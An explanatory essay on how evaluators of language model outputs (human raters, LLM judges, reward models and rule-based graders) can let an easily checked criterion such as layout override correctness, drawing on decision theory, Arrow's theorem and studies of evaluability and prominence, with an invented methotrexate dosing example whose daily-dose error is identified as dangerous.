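# When one easily checked criterion overrides the overall quality of an output

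## What it means for one criterion to veto a better output

Someone judging which of two texts is better usually considers several criteria, including correctness, whether the text answers the question, length, layout and tone. A criterion vetoes an output when failing it settles the verdict, regardless of the output's other merits. Some vetoes are sensible. A veto is a problem when the criterion is salient, meaning that an evaluator notices it at once and can check it easily, and the rejected output is better overall. This has become a practical question because developers use very large numbers of comparisons between texts to rank and train language models.

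In an invented example, a patient with rheumatoid arthritis has just collected a first packet of methotrexate tablets and asks two chatbots how to take them. The first says in plain sentences to take the dose once a week, always on the same day and never daily, and to get medical help at once after taking too much. The second gives a full page with headings, bullet points and sensible remarks on storage and blood tests, but under "Dosage" it says to take the weekly dose every morning, which would be seven times the intended amount. In its 2020 notice *Methotrexate once-weekly for autoimmune diseases*, the UK medicines regulator counted 11 reports since 2006 of serious toxicity after real patients accidentally took the weekly drug daily, and it noted that some overdoses had been fatal. Medsafe's *Spotlight on oral weekly methotrexate* (2025) carries the same warning for New Zealand.

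Now suppose an evaluator goes by layout first. The second answer has headings and the first has none, so the second wins. The evaluator may never have reached the dosage line. What makes this a veto, and not just a careless verdict, is what happens when the short answer improves. Add the reason for the weekly schedule, or a reference to the regulator, and it still loses, because it still has no headings. (One verdict on its own can't show this. A very heavy weight on layout would have produced the same result here, and separating the two takes formal decision rules.)

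### Four kinds of evaluator

The evaluator in the example could be a person, such as a crowd worker, a medical specialist or an anonymous visitor to a public website. It could also be an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to do the rater's job. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) supplied some of the early prompts, which list helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as factors to consider. The list does not specify how to rate an answer that has plenty of depth and detail but is wrong.

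A reward model usually starts out as a language model too, but developers train it on records of which answers people (or other models) preferred, so that it returns a single number for any answer. According to *JudgeStealer* (2026), the practical difference is that users can change an LLM judge's criteria by rewriting the prompt, whereas a reward model's criteria come from its training data and it usually gives no explanation. If the people whose preferences were recorded liked bullet points, that criterion isn't written down anywhere.

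The fourth kind, the rule-based grader, is an ordinary program. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a reasoning model with such a grader. The program checks a final mathematical answer against the known one and runs submitted code against test cases. It separately checks that the model has put its reasoning between the required tags, then adds the accuracy reward and the format reward with equal weight.

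Any of these evaluators can work in two ways. In pointwise judgment, the evaluator scores a single output, for example from 1 to 10. In pairwise judgment, it sees two outputs and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. A veto appears in pointwise judgment as a low score that nothing else in the output can raise, and in pairwise judgment as a lost comparison. DeepSeek used both methods, training its helpfulness reward model on pairs and its safety reward model on single responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe". In pairwise judgment, the order of the two answers can sway an LLM judge. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), a test of such judges, therefore ran every comparison in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as errors.

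Evaluators of all kinds may work from a rubric, a written list of criteria, often with weights. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each item in HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, consists of a criterion, a positive or negative number of points, and a mark for whether the response met the criterion. A rubric for the methotrexate question might award points for the weekly schedule and a few more for readable layout. Someone still has to choose the aggregation, the step that turns the item scores into one result, and that choice determines whether good layout can make up for a dangerous dose.

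### From votes to scores, and from scores to training

A pairwise verdict ranks two answers to one question, so researchers collect many verdicts to rank whole models. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes before learning their names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the official rankings.

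The older way to turn votes into scores is the Elo system from chess, which updates the ratings after every vote. The winner takes points from the loser, and takes more when the result is a surprise. *MedArena* (2026), which collected clinicians' preferences between medical answers, used a starting rating of 1000 and a step size of 4. Under the usual Elo formula, the winner then gains 2 points for beating an equally rated opponent and about 3.6 for beating one rated 400 points higher.

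The Bradley-Terry model instead fits all the votes at once. It gives each model $i$ a hidden strength $\theta_i$ and sets the probability that $i$ beats $j$ at

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

and then finds the strengths under which the recorded votes are most probable. Arena began with Elo and later switched to Bradley-Terry for better statistical estimates, according to *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025). Leaderboards often still print the results on an Elo-like scale. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) gives the conversion as $1500 + (400/\ln 10)\,\theta_i$, on which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons and a lead of 400 points about 91%.

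Adding the same constant to every score leaves every predicted vote unchanged, so only the differences between scores matter. A high score means that a model tends to beat the others on the list, even if all of them give wrong doses. The basic calculation also ignores why a model won, so a vote cast because of the headings counts as much as one cast because of the correct schedule.

Much of language model training uses the same arithmetic. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) divides the technique (RLHF) into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect people's preferences between its answers and fit a reward model to them, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula, so that chosen answers score higher than rejected ones. Finally, they score new answers from the language model with the reward model and adjust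 the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert warns that the "chosen" answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative. When a rule-based grader can check the answers, developers can use its score as the reward instead of training a reward model.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), one algorithm for the final step. The model writes a group of answers to the same question (sixteen for DeepSeek-R1), and the grader scores each. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes answers above the mean more likely and those below it less likely.

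GRPO's division by the standard deviation can give a small format reward as much effect as a large correctness reward. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) describes a reward of 1.0 for a correct answer plus 0.1 for good format. Suppose that all sixteen answers to an easy question are correct and eight of them are well formatted. The scores are 1.1 and 1.0, with a mean of 1.05 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so GRPO adjusts them to +1 and −1. Eight right and eight wrong answers, all with the same format, would also be adjusted to +1 and −1. This isn't a veto, because no correct answer has scored below a wrong one, but format alone determines what the model learns from that question. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves out the division.

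### Better by what standard

A researcher who claims that an evaluator rejected the better output needs a way to tell which output was better without relying on that evaluator's verdict. Agreement with other raters is not enough, because if most raters judge by layout, an evaluator who does the same will look accurate. Tan and colleagues raise this problem with crowdsourced preferences, arguing that on hard questions people may favour an answer that is longer or merely sounds plausible. In the methotrexate case, the regulator's dosing schedule is the independent standard. Research on evaluators has mostly relied on three substitutes for such a standard, each with a known weakness.

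The first is to deliberately damage one thing in a good answer, then ask the evaluator to choose between the original and the damaged copy. Everything else is identical, so the original is better by construction. *MAWILE* (2026) lists several projects of this type, including FBI, which degrades responses in known ways to test whether judges notice.

The weakness of planting flaws is that they tend to be easier to spot than natural ones. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), twelve models reviewed code for the same hardware designs and missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 planted ones. A plausible reason is that a planted bug often changes a single visible symbol, while a real one sits in model-written code that looks right. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) found the same pattern in scientific peer review, where every automatic reviewer it tested did worse on real mistakes than on planted contradictions.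 Machine-written errors seem to be easier for judges even when nobody planted them. In *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), four LLM judges marked real students' exam answers and model-written answers to the same problems. Gemini 3 Pro was off by two points or more on 28.7% of the students' answers and 12.8% of the model-written ones.

The problem is worse when the test material contains a flaw that nobody intended. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) reports a case in which a limit on output length had silently cut off the texts from one source, producing what looked like a bias in the judge. Larger samples and a controlled manipulation only made the false effect more convincing.

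The second standard is a question with a known answer. Tan and colleagues built 350 pairs this way, on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, each with one correct and one incorrect response. They drew both responses from the same model to reduce the differences in style that could sway the judge. This is probably the cleanest of the three standards, but it works only for questions with a checkable answer, which rules out most requests for advice or a poem. Checking only the final answer can also miss errors earlier in the response. *EngTrace* (2025) planted 60 conceptual errors, such as a misstated rule, in clean engineering solutions without changing any digit. All 60 solutions would still match an answer key, and the four LLM judges in the study labelled at most about a third of the planted errors as errors.

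Answer keys are meant to reveal when a minor criterion has overridden correctness, but grading with them can introduce the same error. Tan and colleagues found that their automatic checker had marked some correct solutions wrong over minor formatting. They re-checked every solution with a second model and discarded the cases where the two disagreed. Otherwise, some of the responses labeled "incorrect" would have been correct answers rejected for their format.

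The third standard is a set of expert-written criteria that the evaluator does not see. Researchers compare the evaluator's verdict with how well each output meets those criteria. This suits open questions, which have no single right answer, and it can be done at scale. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote rubrics for HealthBench, with 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations.

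But at that scale, another language model usually decides whether each output meets each criterion. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) compared the GPT-4.1 grader that HealthBench uses with 6,200 grades from physicians and reported a macro-F1 of 0.707, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. So the independent standard itself depends on a fairly fallible LLM judge. Experts don't always agree with each other either, although a precise rubric helps a good deal. In the mathematics study by Mao and colleagues, a second human marker gave the same score as the first on 82% of 50 sampled answers and never differed by two points or more.

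### Two opposite errors

Even with a standard, an evaluator can err in two opposite directions. One is to let a trivial criterion veto when it should not, as layout did in the methotrexate example. Designers sometimes build such a veto into a grader deliberately. The grader in *DeepResearcher* (2025) gives −1 to any incorrectly formatted response and scores the rest by how closely their words match the reference answer, so a perfect answer with a missing tag scores below a well-tagged answer that is entirely wrong. This may be justified, for instance if a program has to find the answer by its tags, but the scores then don't show which answer is more useful to a reader.

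The other error is that a vital criterion fails to veto when it should. Lambert reproduces a prompt for writing rubrics in which "Essential" items are those whose omission "invalidates the response", but the same prompt gives each of them a weight of at most 5. Suppose the weekly schedule is an essential item worth 5 points, and the other items, such as side effects, storage, blood tests and layout, are worth 20 together. If the scorer adds up the points, the long answer with the daily dose can earn all 20 and score 80%. The short correct answer gets 5 for the schedule and perhaps 4 for the advice on overdoses, and scores 36%.

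The point-adder also prefers the dangerous answer, even though it read every line and marked the dose as wrong. A researcher who saw only the two verdicts could not tell it from the layout-first evaluator, yet the layout-first evaluator has to stop treating layout as decisive, while the point-adder has to start treating the dose as decisive.

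## Lexicographic, gated and weighted rules

The layout-first evaluator and the point-adder both picked the dangerous methotrexate answer, but they followed different rules. Decision theorists have studied such rules since at least the 1950s, mostly for choices among gambles, job applicants and consumer goods, but the formulas don't depend on the type of option.

Suppose an evaluator scores two outputs from 1 to 10. Output A gets 9 for correctness, 8 for completeness and 3 for format. Output B gets 4, 6 and 9 on the same criteria. A is more useful unless its format makes it unreadable. Below, $x_i$ is the score of output $x$ on criterion $i$.

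### Five rules, one pair of outputs

A weighted rule multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results:

$$S(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$$

With weights of 0.6 for correctness, 0.3 for completeness and 0.1 for format, A gets 5.4 + 2.4 + 0.3 = 8.1 and B gets 2.4 + 1.8 + 0.9 = 5.1. The rule is compensatory. A's poor format lowers its total, but its correctness more than makes up for that.

A lexicographic rule ranks the criteria by importance and compares outputs the way a dictionary orders words. Output $x$ beats output $y$ if $x_k > y_k$, where $k$ is the first criterion on which the two differ. If correctness comes first, A wins 9 to 4, whatever the other scores are. If format comes first, B wins 9 to 3, and it would still win even if every sentence in it were false.

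A lexicographic semiorder adds a tolerance $\varepsilon$. If $|x_1 - y_1| > \varepsilon$, the output with the higher score on criterion 1 wins. Otherwise, criterion 2 decides. With format first and a tolerance of 3, B still wins because the format scores differ by 6. With a tolerance of 6 or more, correctness decides and A wins.

A gate sets a minimum score $t$ on one criterion $g$ and usually applies some other rule to whatever passes:

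$$G(x) = \begin{cases} S(x) & \text{if } x_g \ge t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A gate of 5 on format reduces A's score to zero, so B wins with 5.1. The same gate on correctness reduces B's score to zero instead. Some developers build gates into training rewards, as in DeepResearcher's format penalty.

Elimination by aspects works through a series of yes/no features, discarding every option that lacks the current one. The online entry *Elimination by aspects* has the example of a traveller who first rules out hotels with fewer than three stars, then narrows the list by distance from the beach. In the original model, which Tversky (1972), in *Elimination by aspects*, put forward, the order is random, and features with more weight are more likely to come up first. For two options this gives

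$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{\text{total weight of features that only A has}}{\text{total weight of features that exactly one of them has}}$$

Suppose the features are correctness of at least 5, completeness of at least 7 and format of at least 5, with the same weights as before. A has the correctness and completeness features, and B has only the format feature, so A wins 90% of the time. In the remaining 10%, format is selected first and A is eliminated, however good the rest of it is.

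### When a heavy weight amounts to a veto

A weighted sum can behave exactly like a lexicographic rule if the top weight is large enough. Suppose $x$ is ahead of $y$ on criterion 1, and let $\delta_1$ be the smallest possible lead. At worst, $y$ is ahead on every other criterion by that criterion's full range $R_i$, the top score minus the bottom one. Then

$$S(x) - S(y) \ge w_1\delta_1 - \sum_{i \ge 2} w_i R_i$$

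and $x$ is certain to win whenever

$$w_1\delta_1 > \sum_{i \ge 2} w_i R_i$$

Three yes/no criteria with weights 4, 2 and 1 meet this condition. The smallest step and the range are both 1, so each weight only has to exceed the sum of the weights below it. Here 4 is more than 2 + 1, and 2 is more than 1. The eight possible combinations get different totals, from 0 to 7, in lexicographic order. If the top weight falls to 3, an output that passes only the top criterion ties with one that passes only the other two, and if the top weight falls to 2.5, the output that passes only the top criterion loses.

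The weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 also meet the condition on yes/no criteria, because 0.6 is more than the other two combined. But they fall far short on a 1-to-10 scale with whole-number scores, where one point of correctness is worth 0.6 and the other two criteria can change the total by up to 0.4 × 9 = 3.6. To meet the condition on that scale, correctness would need more than 90% of the total weight. If scores can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, no finite weight is enough. Readers therefore need both the weights and the scales to tell whether a grader contains a veto.

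By the same condition, the weekly schedule in the methotrexate rubric would have needed more than 20 points, not 5, to be decisive.

A weighted rule can also look lexicographic if the outputs vary too little. Suppose correctness has a weight of 0.6, and completeness and format have a combined weight of 0.4. If two models' answers never differ by more than one point on completeness or format, a one-point lead in correctness always decides the result, because it adds 0.6 and the other criteria can offset at most 0.4. Answers that differed more on completeness and format would show the trade-offs.

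### Tolerances and cycles

A strict lexicographic rule treats any difference on the first criterion as decisive, even a tenth of a point. Goswami, Mitra and Sen (2021), in *A characterization of lexicographic preferences*, argue that this is the rule's main flaw, and that it can work perfectly well where the options never differ by trivial amounts. Relying on small differences is worse when the measurements are noisy. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, imagined an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable. When candidates differ by 3 IQ points or less, the employer takes the more experienced one.

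This seems sensible, but it can produce verdicts that no ranking fits. Suppose an evaluator prefers the longer answer if the lengths differ by more than 100 words, and otherwise the more correct one:

| Output | Words | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | 9 |
| Q | 180 | 7 |
| R | 260 | 5 |

P and Q are 80 words apart, so correctness decides and P wins. Q beats R for the same reason. But R is 160 words longer than P, so R beats P. If each pair is compared equally often, a Bradley-Terry model would give all three outputs the same strength and predict that either output is equally likely to win each comparison, even though the evaluator always picks the same winner for a given pair. An evaluator that gives each output a fixed score on its own can't produce this cycle, because if P scores higher than Q and Q scores higher than R, P must score higher than R.

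Tversky produced such cycles in people. In one experiment, he selected eight of 18 Harvard undergraduates because their earlier choices fitted the pattern. They chose between gambles that paid $4.00 to $5.00 with chances between 7/24 and 11/24. They saw the payoffs as numbers but the chances as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in probability easy to ignore. One participant chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.75 one in 75% of trials, but chose the $4.00 gamble, which had noticeably better odds, over the $5.00 one in 85%.

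The other experiment is closer to judging texts. Students chose between college applicants described by intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility, after reading that ability would naturally matter most. Of 36 students, 15 passed the preliminary selection. About 31% of their triples of choices formed a cycle, compared with the 20% expected under the best-fitting model without systematic cycles. None of them had noticed the cycles, and one said when shown the record, "I must have made a mistake somewhere."

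It is much less clear how common such cycles are. Both experiments used participants selected for their tendency to show the pattern, and options designed to bring it out. In *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) note that the original statistical analysis remained controversial because it did not allow each participant to have a different true order of preference. *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) reconsidered those data along with more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and found no unambiguous evidence of intransitivity. I read the 1969 results as evidence that people can use the rule, but not that they usually do.

 

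A cycle is not proof of a veto either. Tversky also considered evaluators who compare two options criterion by criterion, convert each difference into an advantage or disadvantage, and add these up:

$$x \text{ beats } y \text{ if } \sum_i \phi_i\big(u_i(x_i) - u_i(y_i)\big) > 0$$

Here $u_i$ is the subjective value of a score and $\phi_i$ determines how much a difference of a given size counts. He proved that with three or more criteria, this rule avoids cycles only if every $\phi_i$ is linear, which makes the rule a weighted sum. An evaluator who gives large differences more than proportional weight will therefore produce a cycle among some outputs, even if they use all the information and let every criterion compensate for every other.

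### Whether a single number can express a veto

A well-known result in economics seems to rule out expressing a lexicographic order as a single number, such as a reward model's score. Mandler's *The lexicographic method in preference theory* (2020) credits the result to Gérard Debreu in 1954. The short proof below follows Dean's lecture notes, *Utility Maximization 2*.

Suppose correctness comes first and can take any real value, and that a function $u(\text{correctness}, \text{format})$ reproduces the lexicographic order. At any correctness level $a$, an output with the better format (2) must score higher than one with the worse format (1), so $u(a,2) > u(a,1)$, and there is an interval between the two scores. At any higher level $b$, even the worse-formatted output must score higher than the better-formatted one at level $a$, so $u(b,1) > u(a,2)$. The intervals for different correctness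 levels therefore never overlap. Each interval contains a rational number, so there must be at least as many rationals as reals. But the rationals are countable and the reals are not, so no such function exists.

The proof requires a continuum of correctness levels. Shi, Wang and Zhang (2020), in *On the Utility Function Representability of Lexicographic Preferences*, show that a single number can represent a lexicographic ranking if and only if every criterion before the last has countably many levels. For example, if pass/fail correctness comes first and a continuous format score second, failing outputs can take numbers between 0 and 1 and passing outputs numbers between 1 and 2. This works because the gap between the two correctness levels leaves room for the format score. The weights 4, 2 and 1 work for the same reason.

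Fishburn states in *Ordinal measurement* that any consistent ranking of a countable set, ties included, can be represented numerically. Texts are finite strings from a finite set of characters, so the set of all texts is countable. Debreu's theorem therefore does not rule out a scalar reward for texts that contains a veto, whether a foolish one on layout or a sensible one on dosage.

The limits on encoding a strict order in a single reward are practical. Five criteria with ten levels each have 100,000 combinations, but a 16-bit number has at most 65,536 values, so it can't represent a strict order over all five. Less important criteria also get very little of the scale. With ten yes/no criteria, the weights run 512, 256, 128 and so on down to 1, so the last criterion moves the total by about a tenth of a percent of its range. An alternative, which Mandler traces to John Chipman's 1960 work,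 is to keep an ordered list of numbers for each output and compare the lists one entry at a time. This can represent Debreu's order, but it no longer gives a single reward.

### Criteria that can only be ranked

Every weighted sum assumes that a point of format and a point of correctness are comparable. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, worked out what happens without that assumption. His subject was how scientists choose between theories by accuracy, simplicity, scope and so on. He treated each criterion as a voter who ranks the theories, and then applied the impossibility theorem that Kenneth Arrow had published in 1951 about the votes of different people. The argument is the same for outputs. It uses four conditions:

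- Unrestricted domain: the rule yields an overall ranking whatever the rankings on the separate criteria.
- Weak Pareto: an output that is ahead on every criterion is ahead overall.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of two outputs depends only on how each criterion orders those two.
- Non-dictatorship: no single criterion settles every comparison in which it favours one output.

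With three or more outputs, any rule that meets the first three conditions makes one criterion a dictator, so no rule meets all four. If other criteria break the dictator's ties, the rule is lexicographic, or what Okasha calls a serial dictatorship.

The example shows why a weighted sum doesn't solve the problem. If only the order of the format scores matters, replacing B's 9 with 60 should not change the result, because both are above 3. But it raises B's total from 5.1 to 10.2, and B now beats A. Majority voting across the criteria doesn't work either. Suppose correctness ranks three outputs X, Y, Z, completeness ranks them Y, Z, X, and format ranks them Z, X, Y. Two of the three criteria favour X over Y, two favour Y over Z, and two favour Z over X, so no output beats both of the others.

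Some philosophers of science would accept fit with the data as a dictator, a criterion that always overrides the others. Okasha replies that data are noisy, so always choosing the theory with the better fit rewards fitting the noise. A rule that puts correctness first has a similar problem if its correctness scores are unreliable.

He prefers a solution from the economist Amartya Sen, which is to use more information than rankings. Knowing that one difference in correctness is twice as large as another is not enough if each criterion keeps its own scale. Scores must also be comparable across criteria, but only in a limited way. If every scale has a true zero and no negative values, percentage changes are comparable, and a rule can multiply scores instead of adding them. The unweighted products for A and B are 9 × 8 × 3 and 4 × 6 × 9, both 216, and doubling every format score would leave them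 equal. Multiplication still gives each criterion a veto, since a zero on any of them makes the whole product zero.

Critics have challenged different premises. Michael Morreau rejected the unrestricted domain because some criteria could not have ranked the options differently. New data cannot change which of two theories has fewer parameters, for example, or which of two fixed texts has fewer words. Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, accepted this point but rejected the conclusion, because impossibility results also hold on many smaller domains. He reports a partial answer from John Weymark for two criteria that do not allow ties, one of which has a fixed ranking. Acceptable rules exist in that case, but any three options include at least one pair that a single criterion decides alone.

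In *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, a reply with the same main title, Stegenga doubts that the extra information is available often enough to help. Gaertner and Wüthrich (2015), in *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts*, are more optimistic and propose that the scientist rate each theory on each criterion, from "insufficient" to "very high", and add up the corresponding points. The context, such as building a better engine, is supposed to determine what counts as "sufficiently simple" or "sufficiently accurate". This is close to how a rubric works and has the same weakness, because someone must be able to defend giving "very high" the same worth on every criterion.

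Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, keeps the common grades but objects to turning them into points, because the numbers are arbitrary and a single mistaken grade always shifts the total. He favours Majority Judgment, which takes the median grade. If the scores in the example serve as grades and the criteria count equally, A's median is 8 and B's is 6, so A wins. A's format grade could fall to 1 without changing the median, so format has no veto. But an output with 1 for correctness, 8 for completeness and 9 for format also has a median of 8. The median doesn't depend on which criterion each grade came from, so under equal weights a vital criterion loses its veto along with a trivial one.

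These problems arise only when ranking three or more outputs. With two, Arrow's theorem doesn't apply, and a majority of criteria gives a clear answer.

### A test for a veto

An evaluator's rule usually has to be inferred from its verdicts. The basic test, already tried on the short methotrexate answer, is to leave the losing output's defect unchanged and improve everything else. If the verdict ever flips, the defect was not a veto.

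Improving the losing output may not be enough to tell a weighted rule from a veto. Under a rule that gives format a weight of 0.5, correctness 0.3 and completeness 0.2, B beats A by 6.9 to 5.8. Raising A to 10 for both correctness and completeness brings its total only to 6.5, because A was already near the top of both scales. A tester who stopped there would wrongly report a veto. If B's correctness then drops from 4 to 1, its total falls to 6.0 and A wins with 6.5. The table gives the winner under each rule, with scores in the order correctness, completeness, format.

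| Rule | A (9, 8, 3) v B (4, 6, 9) | A improved to (10, 10, 3) | A improved, B worsened to (1, 6, 9) | Only A's format improved, to (9, 8, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | A | A | A | A |
| Weights 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | B | B | A | A |
| Format first | B | B | B | B |
| Format first, tolerance 3 | B | B | B | A |
| Gate of 5 on format | B | B | B | A |

The last column helps to tell the kinds of veto apart. Under the strict format-first rule, A keeps losing until its format score matches B's. A format score of 5 would distinguish the gate from the tolerance rule, because A would clear the gate and win, but would lose under the tolerance rule, since a 4-point gap behind B is outside the tolerance. No experiment can distinguish a lexicographic rule from a weighted sum that meets the weight condition, since the two give identical verdicts.

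Detecting a halo effect requires an additional measurement. The evaluator may weigh the criteria sensibly but misjudge them, for example by taking a point off correctness because the page looks untidy. To check for this, the tester changes only the format and asks for a separate correctness score each time. If that score changes, there is a halo. With a pure veto, the score stays the same, and the evaluator can acknowledge that A is more correct while still choosing B. With a moderate halo, the verdict can also flip once the real difference in correctness is large enough, but with a very strong one it might not, so the flip test alone can't rule out a halo.

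Correlated criteria can also lead a tester to blame the wrong one for a loss. If careless writers tend to produce both bad layout and wrong answers, badly laid-out answers will lose most of the time even when the evaluator ignores layout. The tester can check for this by repairing the layout without changing the content. If the repaired answer still loses by as much as before, layout was not the reason. The repair must change only one criterion, which is especially hard with length. Adding missing facts to a short answer also makes it longer, so the tester has to replace existing sentences instead.

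Real verdicts also vary between trials, so the tester needs to measure win rates. Under a noisy weighted rule, A's win rate keeps rising as the rest of A improves. Under elimination by aspects, it stops at 90% in the earlier example, because format is still considered first in one trial in ten. A run without flips only puts an upper limit on the flip rate. If the true rate were 10%, there would still be about a 4% chance of seeing no flips in 30 trials.

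Birnbaum (2010) ran tests of this type on people choosing between gambles. One checked whether a supposedly overriding attribute did override the others. Another checked whether two changes, each too small to reverse a choice, could reverse it together, which should not happen if people consult one attribute at a time. Across four studies, the supposedly overriding attribute systematically failed to override the others, and most people combined attributes. These findings may not carry over to judging answers, because a gamble's probability is about as easy to read as its prize, whereas checking whether an answer is correct usually takes far more work than seeing whether it has headings.

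## Why people let an easily judged feature decide

When one criterion is much harder to judge than another, people often rely on the easier one, even if they would say the harder one matters more. Psychologists have several explanations for this, which imply different remedies. According to one, showing an evaluator two outputs side by side should help. According to another, whether this helps depends on which criterion the evaluator already cares about most, and having to pick a winner can make the problem worse.

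### One dictionary or two

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students in Chicago to imagine they were music majors planning to spend $10 to $50 on a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and was like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. One group saw both and said how much they would pay for each. Two other groups each saw only one of the dictionaries.

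Students who saw both dictionaries offered more for the fuller, torn one (t = 7.11, where anything beyond about 2 is conventionally significant). Students who saw only one offered about $24 on average for the intact dictionary and $20 for the torn one, but this is weak evidence that people judging a single dictionary prefer the thinner one (t = 1.69). The evidence for a shift between the two conditions is much stronger (t = 4.56).

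Hsee argues that the number of entries is hard to evaluate on its own. A student who sees one dictionary doesn't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, but knows that a torn cover is bad, so the cover largely determines the price. Seeing both dictionaries lets the student compare the number of entries. Hsee found the same pattern with two imaginary programmers, one with a grade average of 4.9 out of 5 and 10 programs written in a language called KY, the other with an average of 3.0 and 70 programs. Students who saw only one candidate offered a higher salary to the one with high grades. Those who saw both slightly favored the one with more experience (t = 1.65). Students also rated how clear an idea they had of what each figure meant, on a scale from 1 to 4, and averaged 3.7 for the grades and 2.1 for the programs.

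These two experiments don't show whether people were swayed by the grades and the cover because they were easy to judge. Hsee therefore varied how easy a criterion was to judge while keeping the products the same. In one experiment, 202 students priced one or both of two CD players. One held 5 discs and had a distortion of 0.003%, and the other held 20 discs and had a distortion of 0.01%. All the students knew that lower distortion meant better sound. Those who saw a single player offered more for the one that held 20 discs, while those who saw both offered more for the better-sounding one. When Hsee added that distortion in most players ranges from 0.002% to 0.012%, both groups offered more for the better-sounding player.

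In an experiment with TVs, Hsee instead made a feature easier to judge. At first, 98 students had only meaningless ratings for picture clarity and warranty. The TV with the clearer picture got higher offers whether students saw both TVs or only one, though the difference wasn't significant among those who saw one. Hsee then told them that the warranty rating was the warranty's length in months. Students who saw both TVs still offered more for the clearer picture, while those who saw one now tended to offer more for the longer warranty.

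Hsee (1998) has a clearer example than the torn dictionary, which may not have been the better buy for people who care about covers. People judged a dinner set of 24 intact pieces more favourably than a set with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. The larger set is better because its owner could throw away the broken pieces and still have 31 intact ones. People preferred the smaller set only when they saw one set at a time, and the preference reversed when they saw both. In a later review, Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein applied the same explanation to reversals from many studies.

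Evaluability could produce something very close to a veto. If the number of entries means nothing to students, they should value the torn dictionary no more with 40,000 entries than with 20,000, and no improvement in content could make up for the cover. Hsee didn't test this, though. His results show that the easy criterion gains influence when people judge one option alone, which would also happen if they simply gave that criterion more weight.

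Reading two answers side by side also helps less when the reader doesn't know which is better on the hard criterion. Hsee's students knew which direction was better, either because it was obvious (more entries) or because he told them (less distortion). Someone who reads the daily-dose methotrexate answer next to the weekly one will probably notice that they disagree about the dose. That is an advantage over reading either alone, but it doesn't tell the reader which dose is right. An evaluator who can't find out may well go back to judging by the headings.

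Side-by-side viewing can also make a difference look more important than it is. Both CD players' distortion was probably too low to hear, yet students who knew the range of distortion figures paid more for the lower one. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, says that the experiments don't settle whether either way of judging is reliable.

### Picking a winner

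Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, found that the more important attribute counts for more when people choose between options than when they work out a trade-off between them, which is called the prominence effect. In their best-known problem, one road safety program would cost $55 million a year and leave 500 people dead in accidents, while another would cost $12 million and leave 570 dead. When one group chose between them, 67% took the more expensive program.

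Another group saw the same programs with one number missing and filled it in to make the two equally attractive. This task, called matching, reveals a preference indirectly. Someone who says the expensive program would be as good as the other at $40 million should reject it at $55 million. Only 4% of the matching answers implied a preference for the expensive program. It costs $43 million more and saves 70 more lives, or about $614,000 per life. Two thirds of the people choosing acted as if a life was worth at least that much, while nearly everyone who matched gave an answer that implied a lower value.

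The usual interpretation is that people need a reason to choose, and "it saves more lives" is a good reason that takes no arithmetic. Matching requires people to state how many dollars a life is worth. Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, extended the result to other tasks. People favoured the option that was better on the most important attribute more often when choosing or saying how strongly they preferred one option than when matching or giving monetary values. Results from rating scales fell in between.

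The mechanism is less certain than the effect. Tversky and his colleagues proposed that the weight people give each feature depends on the task. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) ran three experiments in which people either rated the attractiveness of gambles or gave buying prices for them. The order of preference changed with the task, but not in the way that changing weights would predict. They concluded that people use a different process to combine the information in each task. The weights that an evaluator's designer estimates from scores may therefore not carry over to pairwise choices.

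Evaluability and prominence lead to different predictions when a rater considers layout the most important criterion and finds correctness hard to judge from one answer. If evaluability explains the rater's judgment, seeing a second answer should give correctness more influence. If prominence explains it, having to choose between the two answers should give layout more influence, and the rater would do better to score them or state how much correctness would make up for the missing headings. The two explanations agree only if the rater already considers correctness most important.

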